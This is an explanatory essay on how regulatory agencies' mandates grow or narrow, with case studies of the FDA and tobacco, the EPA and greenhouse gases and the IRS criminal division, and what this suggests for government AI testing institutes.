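# Mission Creep and Mandate Narrowing in Regulatory Agencies, and What They Suggest for AI Institutes

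## What an agency's mandate is and how its breadth is measured

A legislature decides that medicines should be safe or that banks should not fail, and often leaves a specialized agency's chemists, physicians or accountants to work out what that means for a particular drug or bank. The agency's mandate, or remit, is the set of tasks, subjects and powers that a statute, an executive order or a minister's instruction gives it. Few agencies keep the mandate they began with. Lawmakers add duties after a scandal, presidents and ministers redirect staff, courts reinterpret old laws, and managers take on work that nobody assigned them. Scholars of public administration have long argued over whether an agency does better with a broad mandate or a narrow one. Since 2023 the question has also applied to the small government institutes that test advanced AI models.

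### Why legislatures delegate

The most obvious reason is expertise. Few legislators can judge a toxicology study, and a law may change nothing without skilled staff to enforce it. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Narayan (2026), pointed to the early factory laws, which Parliament had passed to protect children in the mills. They achieved little because the state could not enforce them. To fix this, Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

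*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how a regulator's organization affects its work, describes lawmakers who also delegate to protect a decision from later majorities and from their own changes of mood. This gives firms a more stable environment and officials a reason to develop deep knowledge of one field. It also makes the agency less accountable, because voters have less influence over it when politicians cannot easily steer it.

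The British government's reasons for setting up its AI institute were closer to the factory example. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, that only governments could run tests requiring secret national security knowledge, and that officials could not write good rules for a technology they did not understand.

### Regulators, standards bodies, research bodies and evaluators

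The word "agency" covers bodies with different jobs. A regulator writes or enforces binding rules and can punish firms that break them, as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission does for hazardous household goods. A standards body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, publishes technical specifications and measurement methods, which firms follow voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. A research body produces knowledge or pays others to produce it. An evaluator tests a particular product or system and reports the results, and someone else decides what to do about them.

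Many agencies combine these jobs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes how government researchers at the US car safety regulator crash cars with dummies inside, analyze and publish the data, and then prescribe national safety standards. An AI institute tests and analyzes models but does not prescribe standards. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that the British institute "is not a regulator". If its staff and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the staff have no power to stop the release.

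### The AI institutes

An AI institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models, usually without power to compel companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organizations in ten other countries. The American one sits within NIST and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Staff at these institutes test models before and after release, look for ways around the models' safeguards, and brief policymakers. The institutes are small. UK AISI has a little over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISSI has $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget, and had no permanent director in November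 2026. They also depend on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, an interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri put at 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. Britain may gain powers of compulsion. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that ministers had tabled a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems.

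### Where a mandate is written, and who can change it

An agency's mandate is usually spread across several documents written by different people. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists congressional mandates, presidential executive orders, federal policies and the needs of industry among the drivers of the agency's AI work.

A statute is the hardest of these to alter, because only the legislature can amend it. A body has statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it and sets its duties, so the executive cannot change them alone. The American AI center lacked this footing in June 2026, when a committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to provide it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032.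 An authorization only permits spending, and the money itself comes from a separate appropriations act. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The bill also capped the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. A statute can therefore fix an agency's limits as well as its duties, and a low ceiling in a statute may be harder to raise than one in a yearly budget.

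An executive order needs only a president's signature, and the next president can revoke it the same way. A later order can also change which agencies it covers. When Carrigan and Poole wrote in 2015, only executive-branch agencies had to send draft rules to the White House budget office for review. A presidential order of February 2025 extended the requirement to independent agencies.

Ministers and department heads can do a good deal with less formality than that. On July 22, 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the Prime Minister was moving UK AISI into the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government, and distributing the work of the institute's old department among several others. In the United States, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported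 the center's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives.

Congress can set part of an agency's mandate through appropriations. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the fiscal 2026 wording, which directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, but "up to" $10 million to work through the AI center. The wording is from an explanatory statement that accompanies the appropriations act, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026). The act gives that statement the same weight in allocating funds as a conference committee's report, and the money covers a single fiscal year, so appropriators can revise this part of the mandate every year without amending the law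 that created the agency.

The mission statement comes last, and an agency's managers or its parent department can rewrite it quickly. The AI Security Institute's very short statement on the British government's website is about giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and developing ways to reduce them. It is general enough to cover a great many projects, but it gives the institute no authority over anyone. After the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, its own website still placed it in its former department, which is some evidence that such texts only loosely match the formal position.

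Which document matters depends on the change someone wants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like UK AISI to help build up Britain's private AI testing industry. That would go beyond its present remit as a research body, and they think it would need a deliberate political decision. A right to demand models from companies would instead need legislation. An institute that rests on ministerial decisions can therefore gain or lose tasks quickly, but it cannot gain powers over private firms without legislation.

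### Three kinds of breadth

As Carrigan and Poole show, an agency can be narrow in one respect and broad in another, so its breadth can't be measured on a single scale. Legislators can build an agency around a problem, an industry or a task. The Consumer Product Safety Commission addresses one problem, dangerous products, across many manufacturers. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority oversees one industry, offshore oil and gas. The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department performs one task, litigation, against firms of every kind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *USDA Reorganization* (2025) makes a simpler distinction between subject and function. The US Forest Service does everything to do with forests, including research and administration, while the National Science Foundation does one thing, research, on many subjects.

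Mandate breadth therefore needs three separate counts:

- **Harms covered**: the kinds of damage the agency has to prevent or study, such as poisoning, bank failure or cyberattack.
- **Functions held**: the kinds of work it does, chiefly research, testing, rule-making, enforcement and promotion, which means helping an industry to grow or sell.
- **Industries served**: the sectors whose firms it deals with.

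The table compares four kinds of body on these measures. The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, and the EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.

| Body | Harms covered | Functions held | Industries served |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Narrow: injury to health from unsafe or ineffective products | Broad: rule-making, product approval, inspection, enforcement, research | Several: food, medicines, medical devices, cosmetics, tobacco |
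| EPA | Fairly broad: pollution of air, water and land | Broad: rule-making, enforcement, research, grants | Very broad: almost any industry that pollutes |
| Bank supervisor | Narrow: bank failure, and sometimes mistreatment of customers | Fairly broad: rule-making, examination, enforcement | Narrow: banking |
| AI institute | Broad: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over AI systems, manipulation of people | Narrow: testing, research and voluntary guidance, with promotion added in the US | Narrow: a few AI developers |

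The AI institute looks unusual among these agencies because it covers many harms but tests few firms. The harms are many because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes, the most advanced AI can serve many purposes, while a conventional tool performs one task. UK AISI's research areas include cyber misuse, whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, and how society can cope as critical sectors adopt them. The industry count here covers only the firms an agency deals with. It therefore leaves out the hospitals, banks and power companies where the tested firms' models end up, since the institute does not inspect hospitals or banks.

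The British and American institutes differ most in their functions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American center's public page, describes voluntary testing agreements and unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also lists guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments among the center's tasks. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) included the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy among the center's focus areas. Both are promotional tasks, assigned alongside testing to a center with a very small budget.

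These counts are rough. Carrigan and Poole note that a regulator weighing the costs and benefits of its rules can treat them as two goals or as one, efficient regulation. The count also depends on the level of government, since a ministry almost always has more missions than an agency inside it, and the agency more than any of its divisions. The bank supervisor in the table covers one harm if its mandate is only prudential regulation, which limits the risks that banks take, and two if it must also protect their customers. Britain's former Financial Services Authority and the supervision department of the Bank of Israel each had both duties. The counts can be used to compare agencies of similar rank, but they are too imprecise for arithmetic.

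### Expertise, capture and durability

Arguments about mandate breadth are mostly about its effect on three outcomes that are hard to measure: how much an agency's staff know, whom the agency ends up serving, and how long it lasts.

Expertise is the knowledge and skill that staff bring to their subject. Researchers rarely observe it directly, so they use substitutes such as the Program Assessment Rating Tool, with which the White House budget office under President George W. Bush graded nearly every federal program on its purpose, planning, management and results. Those grades reflect how well examiners thought a program worked, not what its staff knew. Headcounts are worse, because they don't show whether technical staff have the right skills. Central banks are the exception among public bodies, because inflation gives outsiders a fairly clear measure of performance. Carrigan and Poole report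 that independence helps an agency build expertise and that expertise wins it more independence, so finding the two together does not show which came first.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's own actions consistently steer regulation toward its interest and away from the public's. To prove it, a researcher has to establish what the public interest required, show that the agency repeatedly departed from it, and trace the departures to the industry. A lenient decision can also result from a small budget, a weak statute or an honest judgment. Carrigan and Poole found little systematic evidence even for the popular claim that agencies funded by industry fees become captured. Capture is harder still to prove at AI institutes, because their staff have to work closely with developers to test unreleased models, and so close contact is very weak evidence of capture.

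Durability is an agency's chance of continuing to exist, whether or not it keeps its original purpose. Anyone counting how many agencies have ended has to decide what qualifies as an ending. The US Immigration and Naturalization Service disappeared, but its missions continued inside the Department of Homeland Security. The Social Security Administration kept its name when Congress gave it disability claims to judge, but the new work pushed employees who had mainly paid out benefits to take a much more adversarial stance toward applicants. The American AI center has changed its name twice and changed direction, yet a count of surviving organizations would record only that it still exists.

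Selection also complicates the study of all three outcomes, because legislatures do not assign mandates at random. They may give an agency several conflicting duties because its field is politically difficult, and an agency in such a field might perform poorly or attract heavy lobbying whatever the breadth of its mandate. A simple comparison of agencies with broad and narrow mandates therefore mixes the effect of breadth with the effect of whatever led lawmakers to choose it.

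## Mission creep, and how it differs from expansion ordered by others

An agency's growth is mission creep when the new work goes beyond the remit that the authorizing body set, builds up gradually, and is driven mainly by the agency itself. When a legislature, court or executive assigns the work, the growth is delegated expansion, however large it is. People often use "mission creep" for any growth in an agency's work, but the narrower meaning is more useful.

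Delegated expansion is very common. *Beyond Agency Core Mission* (Lee, 2016), a law review article on how Congress divides regulatory work among agencies, cites a count in which nearly 80% of delegations between 1947 and 1992 went to existing agencies. In 1977, for example, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, to help enforce a new law against bribing foreign officials. The SEC objected that the task did not fit its mission. Congress assigned it the task anyway because SEC staff already had experience with foreign investigations, and the Justice Department would have had to duplicate that capability.

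The sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement in 1940 as the process by which officials come to treat a means as an end. For example, safety inspectors with a target for the number of visits may start choosing the sites that take the least time. This differs from both mission creep and expansion ordered by others because the inspectors' mandate stays the same size and they may take on no new work.

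Creep can be hard to distinguish from delegated expansion, because officials lobby for the powers they want. In the 1970s the EPA lost a court case against the Interior Department over air pollution from offshore drilling. EPA officials lobbied hard for authority over this pollution, and Congress granted it eleven years later. The EPA drove that growth, but Congress approved it before it took effect, so it was delegated expansion. Officials can also act on their own initiative without leaving their remit. In the early 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to police environmental claims in advertising, after talks with eight state attorneys general and with no new instruction from Congress. One of its commissioners doubted that it was suited to the work, but the FTC already had authority over deceptive advertising, so this did not meet the first condition for creep.

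### The term as an accusation

People also use "mission creep" as a complaint, and they don't always check what the law allowed. The National Taxpayers Union, in *"Mission Creep" Leads to Costly Duplication and Ineffectiveness*, applies the term to agencies that expand without approval from Congress or the executive. Its main example is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which began with communicable diseases and moved into chronic illness, injuries and birth defects. The group dates the change to 1992, when the words "and Prevention" were added to the agency's name, and reports that the CDC now duplicates work at more than 19 other agencies. But Congress added those words by statute, and it ordered the CDC's birth defects center in the Children's Health Act of 2000. The overlap with other agencies may well waste money, but much of this growth was delegated.

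Many such disputes are about how to read an old statute with broad wording. Defenders of the agency rely on the text, while critics ask what lawmakers intended, as happened in the dispute over the EPA and greenhouse gases. Courts sometimes settle the legal question. Lee describes critics who held that cybersecurity was not one of the FTC's missions, whatever its legal authority. A federal appeals court upheld that authority in 2015, but critics could still consider the work unwise.

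### Why agencies grow, and why they sometimes refuse

The best-known explanation of agency growth comes from the economist William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that officials' pay, prestige and power rise with their budget, so the head of a bureau tries to get the largest budget possible. In his model, the legislature knows what a service is worth to it but not what it costs. The bureau is the only supplier, and its head can make the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

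Suppose, for example, that Q inspections are worth 100Q − Q² to the legislature and cost 60 each. The efficient number is 20, where one more inspection is worth just what it costs. The bureau's head instead proposes 40, twice as many. Total value and total cost are then both 2,400, so the legislature is no better off than with no inspections.

The model concerns how much of a single service an agency provides. Applying it to mission creep requires the further assumption that new tasks bring new money. It then predicts that agency heads will accept almost any task that comes with funding. Critics replied that a bigger budget rarely raises an official's salary. Niskanen later revised the theory to say that officials pursue the discretionary budget, which is what remains after they pay for the work the legislature requires.

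The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the prediction was wrong. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he described executives who turned down work that would have enlarged their agencies. J. Edgar Hoover, for instance, long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement. Wilson thought executives did this because they want autonomy more than money. They want a task that clearly belongs to their agency, with few rivals and few political enemies, and they avoid work that their staff would regard as foreign to the organization.

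Daniel Carpenter, another political scientist, traces bureaucratic autonomy to reputation in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), which follows several US departments from 1862 to 1928. Politicians find it hard to overrule officials who have persuaded several separate groups, such as farmers, scientists and women's organizations, that their agency provides something nobody else can. Those officials can then start programs of their own, which Congress later ratifies. One of Carpenter's cases is the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the FDA. Its chief, Harvey Wiley, helped build the coalition behind the food and drug law of 1906. If Carpenter is right, creep and delegated expansion are sometimes two stages of one process, because the legislature ends up ordering what officials have already begun.

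*Agency, Activism, and the Expansion of the Regulatory State* (Topel 2023) presents a model in which regulatory agencies attract people who favor more regulation, and courts and politicians only partly restrain them. The model predicts too much regulation on average, with the greatest excess where the underlying problem does the least harm and where oversight is weak. It shows what would follow if such people filled the agencies, but it can't show how many of them there are.

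### The core mission model and its costs

Wilson also argued that staff work better when they share a sense of mission, and many lawyers and regulators have turned this into a rule about mandates. Under this rule, which Lee calls the core mission model, each agency should have a narrow central purpose, Congress should avoid giving it tasks outside that purpose, and its managers should put the central tasks first.

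An agency's core mission is usually narrower than its mandate. Statutes seldom identify the core mission, but in practice it consists of the agency's original duties and later ones that fit with them. For example, Congress created the SEC in 1934 and added the regulation of investment advisers to its duties in 1940. Most people count that regulation as part of the SEC's core mission, but not the foreign bribery law, although the commission has enforced it vigorously.

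The model helps by lowering what Lee calls intra-agency coordination costs, the effort needed to make staff care about a task, learn how to do it, and weigh it sensibly against their other tasks. Lee's example is the rules for corporate proxy ballots, which shareholders use to vote. The SEC's staff could easily take on these rules because the work protects investors. If Congress had given the job to the FDA, the agency's staff would have lacked the interest and knowledge to do it, and would have had no obvious way to balance shareholders' votes against public health.

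But the model has two drawbacks. Staff who concentrate on the core neglect everything else that Congress assigned, and usually no other agency has the authority to step in. Lee's examples are the Forest Service, whose staff favored timber over wildlife, and the banking regulators who did little about consumer mortgages before the 2007 crisis. The second drawback is for Congress. If it gives each purpose its own agency, the purposes still conflict, officials have to settle those conflicts across departments, and some staff and equipment are duplicated. Lee proposes putting a task in an existing agency with a different core mission when coordination between separate agencies, plus duplication, would be a greater burden than coordination inside one. As Lee concedes, nobody can measure these burdens accurately, so the rule is mostly a reminder of what to compare.

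Much of the confusion about mission creep comes from conflating an agency's core mission with its legal mandate. Work can fall outside the core mission and still be well within the mandate. A court can strike down an action for exceeding the agency's statute, but not merely for being peripheral to its mission.

### Tax investigators who preferred other crimes

Direct evidence on creep is scarce, and one of the few studies to look for it concerns the Criminal Investigation Division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. In *A Qualitative Inquiry into Mission Creep at the Criminal Investigation Division*, Warren, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 current and retired special agents (the division's investigators) about their careers, their proudest and most frustrating cases, any case that a lack of resources had hindered, and how managers directed their choice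 of cases. They concluded that agents' personal preferences had moved the division's effort away from its primary purpose, and that managers had failed to restrain this drift.

A related paper, *Mission creep from within at the IRS*, surveyed 348 current and former agents. Managers wanted agents to pursue the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax the government collects, but only about a quarter of investigations did so. Most of the others concerned drug-related money laundering, Ponzi schemes and identity theft. Agents chose these cases because investigating legally earned income involves a lot of paperwork and many agents prefer a crime with an identifiable victim.

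None of the accounts of growth quite predicts this. The agents were not seeking a bigger budget for the division, and they were leaving its core work for peripheral work, whereas Lee describes the neglect of peripheral work.

The evidence has limits. Warren had worked as a special agent for more than two decades, according to Radford University, where Warren now teaches. That experience probably helped with access, but it may also have shaped what the interviewers listened for. Thirty people can show that a motive exists, but not how common it is. Retired agents may also be describing old practices. *Good Jobs Finding Bad Guys* (Warren and Fogarty 2024), another study of the division, drew on 28 retired agents and only four active ones. Questions about cases that made agents proud or frustrated invite them to talk about their preferences, so the answers may understate other causes.

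There are at least two other plausible causes. One is that agents depend partly on the civil audit divisions for tax leads, and these had become rare. ICIJ's *IRS criminal referrals to US prosecutors hit a 40-year low in 2024* (2024) reported that only 4% of the criminal division's investigations that year had started with such leads, roughly half the share of four years earlier. The other is pressure from Congress and the public to put agents on identity theft, which ACAMS Today's *IRS Criminal Investigation* (2016) described.

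The first condition fits worst. The division's statutory jurisdiction had grown over the years to include money laundering and currency violations, according to the encyclopedia entry *IRS Criminal Investigation*, so much of the work that agents preferred was authorized by law. They had shifted effort within a mandate that Congress had already widened, which is mission creep only in a looser sense than the one defined above.

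### The FDA and tobacco: eighty years of refusal

The FDA's history with tobacco is a harder case because, over a century, the agency refused to regulate it, claimed the authority to do so, lost in court and then received that authority from Congress. The Supreme Court's opinions in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), reproduced on FindLaw, cover much of the early history.

In 1914 the Bureau of Chemistry announced that it had no authority over tobacco unless the seller made therapeutic claims. In 1938 the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act extended the definition of a drug to articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". FDA officials had drafted this wording themselves, mainly to reach slimming products, and had told senators that it was very broad. They still did not apply the new definition to cigarettes. Four bills to give the FDA authority over tobacco failed between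 1963 and 1965, and Congress passed a law on warning labels instead.

The agency's leaders did not seem to regret this. Commissioner Charles Edwards testified in 1972 that the Act did not cover cigarettes sold for pleasure, and the FDA held that if it did, they would have to come off the market, since nobody could prove them safe. When the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health petitioned the FDA in 1977 to regulate cigarettes, the agency refused. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 1980 and observed that any expansion of the statute was up to Congress.

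None of the conditions for mission creep held in this period. Outsiders repeatedly offered the FDA a larger mandate, but its officials kept declining. This fits Wilson's account well, since regulating cigarettes would have brought the agency into conflict with a powerful industry and perhaps legally required it to ban a product that tens of millions of people used. The Consumer Product Safety Commission received an even clearer warning against regulating tobacco. It had also denied having authority over cigarettes, and after a federal judge told it to reconsider, Congress removed tobacco from its remit in 1976, before it could act.

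### The 1996 rule and the Supreme Court

In August 1995 the FDA proposed to regulate cigarettes and smokeless tobacco after all. It received more than 700,000 public comments and issued the final rule a year later. The FDA reasoned that nicotine is a drug because it causes addiction and alters mood, and that a cigarette is a device for delivering it. It considered these effects "intended" because they were foreseeable, customers bought cigarettes to get them, and company documents showed that manufacturers designed their products to provide them. The rule prohibited sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check the age of customers under 27, and restricted vending machines and advertising.

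Justice Breyer's dissent gives three reasons for the FDA's change of mind: the company documents had become available only in the early 1990s, scientists had reached a firm consensus on the harm and on addiction, and a new administration had a different attitude to regulation. The last reason makes it less clear who drove the change, because President Clinton publicly backed the rule. But the FDA did the work and developed the legal theory, so the third condition mostly held. The second condition clearly did not hold, because the FDA claimed authority over a whole industry in one very public step.

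That left the first condition, on which judges disagreed. A district court upheld the FDA's authority, an appeals court reversed, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Act requires any drug or device on the market to be safe for its intended use. The FDA had itself found tobacco unsafe, so it would have to ban tobacco if the Act covered it. But Congress had passed six laws on smoking since 1965, each time assuming that cigarettes would stay on sale. She concluded that the Act did not cover tobacco and that the FDA could not claim authority Congress had withheld, however serious the problem.

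The FDA had tried to avoid this trap by arguing that a ban would itself be dangerous, because of withdrawal symptoms and a black market. Breyer defended the argument with hypothetical numbers. If unregulated smoking kills four people in a thousand, regulated smoking one, and a ban two, a health statute that compels the ban makes little sense. O'Connor replied that the Act required judging whether the product itself is safe for its user, not whether a ban would do more harm than good. The justices also disagreed about the failed bills. O'Connor thought Congress had known of the FDA's denials and legislated on that basis. Breyer pointed out that bills to remove tobacco from the FDA's authority had also failed in the 1990s, and thought neither set of failures proved anything.

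After the ruling, the 1996 rule met two of the three conditions for mission creep, because it was unauthorized and the agency had driven it. It failed the third because it was not gradual. That condition is worth keeping, though some people would drop it, because sudden and gradual growth face different checks. A sudden claim to regulate a large industry brings lawsuits within days, and judges decide whether it is lawful, but small additions to an agency's work may never give anyone enough reason to sue. Lee notes that the Court did not ask whether tobacco belonged to the FDA's core mission. Tobacco might well have belonged there, given the agency's concern with public health.

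### The 2009 Act and the tobacco center

Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* records. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act addressed O'Connor's problem by replacing the test of safety and effectiveness, for tobacco, with a test of what is appropriate for protecting public health, and by prohibiting the FDA from banning cigarettes outright. This delegated expansion gave the FDA roughly the power it had claimed in 1996, and more.

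The Act also created a separate Center for Tobacco Products. Wilson had recommended giving work outside an agency's core its own unit, so that the staff who do it have their own prospects of promotion. Truth Initiative's *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control* explains that fees from manufacturers and importers of cigarettes, cigars and other traditional tobacco products pay for the whole center, so it does not compete for funds with, say, the FDA's food program. Congress also requires annual reports, and FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities* lists what each must contain, including the fees collected, the amount unspent, and spending on enforcement, public education and research.

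In 2016 the FDA extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes. Its own officials chose to do this, but they stayed within their remit because the Act expressly allowed them to add other tobacco products by regulation. Nor was it a way to get more money, since e-cigarette companies pay no fees on those products, according to The Examination, an investigative news outlet. The health department had asked Congress to change this. The center gained a large new industry to regulate, while the older ones continued to fund the work.

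### Tobacco regulation in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the government placed the center's director, Brian King, on leave and sent dismissal notices to dozens of its staff. Marshall Independent's *FDA tobacco official is removed from post* (2025) reported that those notified included everyone in two offices that had drafted regulations and set policy. Because industry fees paid the salaries, the cuts saved taxpayers nothing. Nineteen state attorneys general sued over the wider layoffs at the health department and won a preliminary injunction. The government later canceled the FDA layoffs and reinstated the center's staff, according to CSP Daily News' *US government cancels FDA layoffs*.

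Policy also changed. On May 7, 2026, the center's acting director described review before sale as the foundation of a well-regulated market (Koplow, *CTP Acting Director Statement*, 2026). That month the FDA approved its first e-cigarettes in flavors other than tobacco and menthol, made by Glas, bringing the number of legal vaping products to 45 (Tobacco Reporter, *FDA Authorizes Four New ENDS Products*). Days later, the FDA issued guidance that it would choose not to act against some e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches sold without approval. The center's own staff had not written the guidance, according to Fortune's *FDA's tobacco center just drafted new rules* (2026).

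King, by then out of government, saw less willingness to enforce the rules against flavored products. By contrast, Hoffer and Macumber-Rosin, of the Tax Foundation, a policy research group, argue that the center's earlier policies kept less harmful alternatives off the market and pushed customers toward illegal ones. They think a more permissive policy serves the Act's public health purpose better than strict enforcement did.

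Whoever is right, this was not mission creep. The statute had not changed, the center was not taking on a new subject, and much of the pressure came from officials above it. Under the guidance, the center made less use of powers it still held in law. Such a reduction is hard to challenge because American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. Meanwhile, ordinary approvals continued. On October 30, 2026, FDA's *CTP Newsroom* announced that 24 Velo nicotine pouches could go on sale.

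## Mandate narrowing and the ways it is done

Mandate narrowing is the removal of subjects, functions or powers from an agency. It is formal when the agency's legal authority changes, and practical when the authority remains but the agency can no longer use it. Weakening a rule does not count as narrowing, because a later administrator can tighten it again under the same law. For example, the EPA would narrow its mandate by concluding that the law gives it no authority over soot, but not by relaxing a limit on soot.

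### Six routes

Governments narrow mandates in six main ways, which differ in how much attention they attract and how hard they are to undo.

| Route | Who decides | Visibility | Difficulty of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal or transfer by statute | Legislature | High | High: needs another statute |
| Court ruling | Judges | High | Very high: needs a new statute or a later court willing to overrule |
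| Budget rider | Legislators who write spending bills | Low | Low on paper, often high in practice |
| Reorganization | President, prime minister or legislature | Medium | Medium: the work can move back, but teams break up |
| New priorities or a new name | President, minister or agency head | Medium | Low: a successor can change them again |
| Loss of staff or money | Executive or legislature | Low | Low for money, high for expertise |

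Congress passed a statute in 1976 that took tobacco away from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and another in 2010 that moved consumer protection from the bank regulators to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A statute can also suspend a power. *Eliminating the Foundation*, a Harvard legal analysis by Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), mentions a charge on methane from the oil and gas industry that Congress created and then delayed for ten years.

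A court narrows a mandate by ruling that a statute never granted a power the agency claimed. Congress can then grant that power explicitly, but it took nine years to do so after the FDA lost its tobacco case in 2000.

A budget rider is a condition in a spending law, often one sentence long, that forbids an agency to use its money for some purpose. It expires with the budget, but legislators usually draft each new budget from the previous year's text, so a rider can last for decades. For example, federal law lets people who have lost the right to own a gun apply to get it back, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives used to decide these applications. In 1992 Congress barred the bureau from spending anything on applications from individuals, and it renewed the ban for more than thirty years without repealing the law.

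Reorganization moves work to another part of government, where managers may care less about it. American presidents could once do this by submitting a plan that took effect unless Congress objected, but that power lapsed in 1984. A British prime minister can do it by announcement, which is how UK AISI came under the Cabinet Office.

Changing priorities is faster than any of these methods, because an order from above can take staff off a subject within days. Renaming an agency removes none of its powers, but it shows staff and job applicants which work those in charge now value.

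Mandate narrowing is hardest for outsiders to notice when it happens through loss of staff or money, because the agency's statute stays the same. The EPA closed its research office in 2025 with no change to environmental laws, and the administration tried to dismiss most of the CFPB's employees while the act that created the bureau remained in force. A later government can restore a budget in a year, but rebuilding a specialist team takes much longer.

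### How the EPA gained authority over greenhouse gases

President Nixon created the EPA through a reorganization plan that took effect in December 1970. The plan narrowed the mandates of three departments by transferring to the EPA the Interior Department's work on water pollution, the health department's work on air pollution and the Agriculture Department's registration of pesticides.

Most of the EPA's later growth was delegated expansion through separate statutes, including the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Clean Water Act of 1972, the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 and the Superfund law of 1980 on contaminated land. No single act sets out the EPA's purpose, so a dispute about whether it may regulate a substance usually depends on one section of one statute. Disputes about its authority over greenhouse gases have had different outcomes under different sections of the Clean Air Act.

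Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the administrator's judgment, contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 1999 environmental groups petitioned the agency to regulate greenhouse gases under this section, and in 2003 the EPA refused. Kranz and colleagues recount that the agency argued the Act covered only local pollution. It also cited the Supreme Court's tobacco decision as a warning against reading such a broad power into an old law, and said that regulation would be unwise even if it were lawful.

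Massachusetts and other states sued, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The majority found that the Act's definition of an air pollutant clearly covered greenhouse gases. It distinguished the tobacco case, in which authority over cigarettes would have forced the FDA to ban them, because authority over exhaust gases required nothing so extreme. The EPA also could not name any later act of Congress that conflicted with this authority. The Court held that the agency had to make a scientific judgment about whether the gases contribute to climate change, and could not refuse to do so on the grounds that regulation was bad policy.

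The EPA had resisted this larger mandate until a court imposed it, so the growth was not mission creep. In December 2009, under a new president, the agency made the scientific judgment the Court had asked for. In its endangerment finding, it concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute to the problem. The finding took effect in January 2010, according to Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?* The finding itself imposed no restrictions, but the EPA needed it to set greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency issued the first standards in 2010 and later made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities.

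### The major questions doctrine

The EPA had less success when it applied the same reasoning to other parts of the Act. One section requires permits for large industrial sites whose emissions exceed certain thresholds, which Congress set with ordinary pollutants in mind. Many office buildings and hotels emit enough carbon dioxide to exceed them. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not require a permit because of greenhouse gases alone, but could regulate these gases at sites that already needed a permit for other pollutants.

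The next dispute concerned power plants, which section 111 covers. A standard under this section usually reflects what a plant can achieve with better equipment. The EPA's Clean Power Plan of 2015 went further by relying on a shift in generation from coal to gas, and from both to wind and solar power. In 2019, after a change of president, the agency repealed the plan and adopted a narrower reading of its own mandate, three years before the Supreme Court ruled on the issue. According to the Court's description (2022), the agency reasoned that section 111 allowed only measures that a plant could put into operation on its own site, and that the plan raised a "major question".

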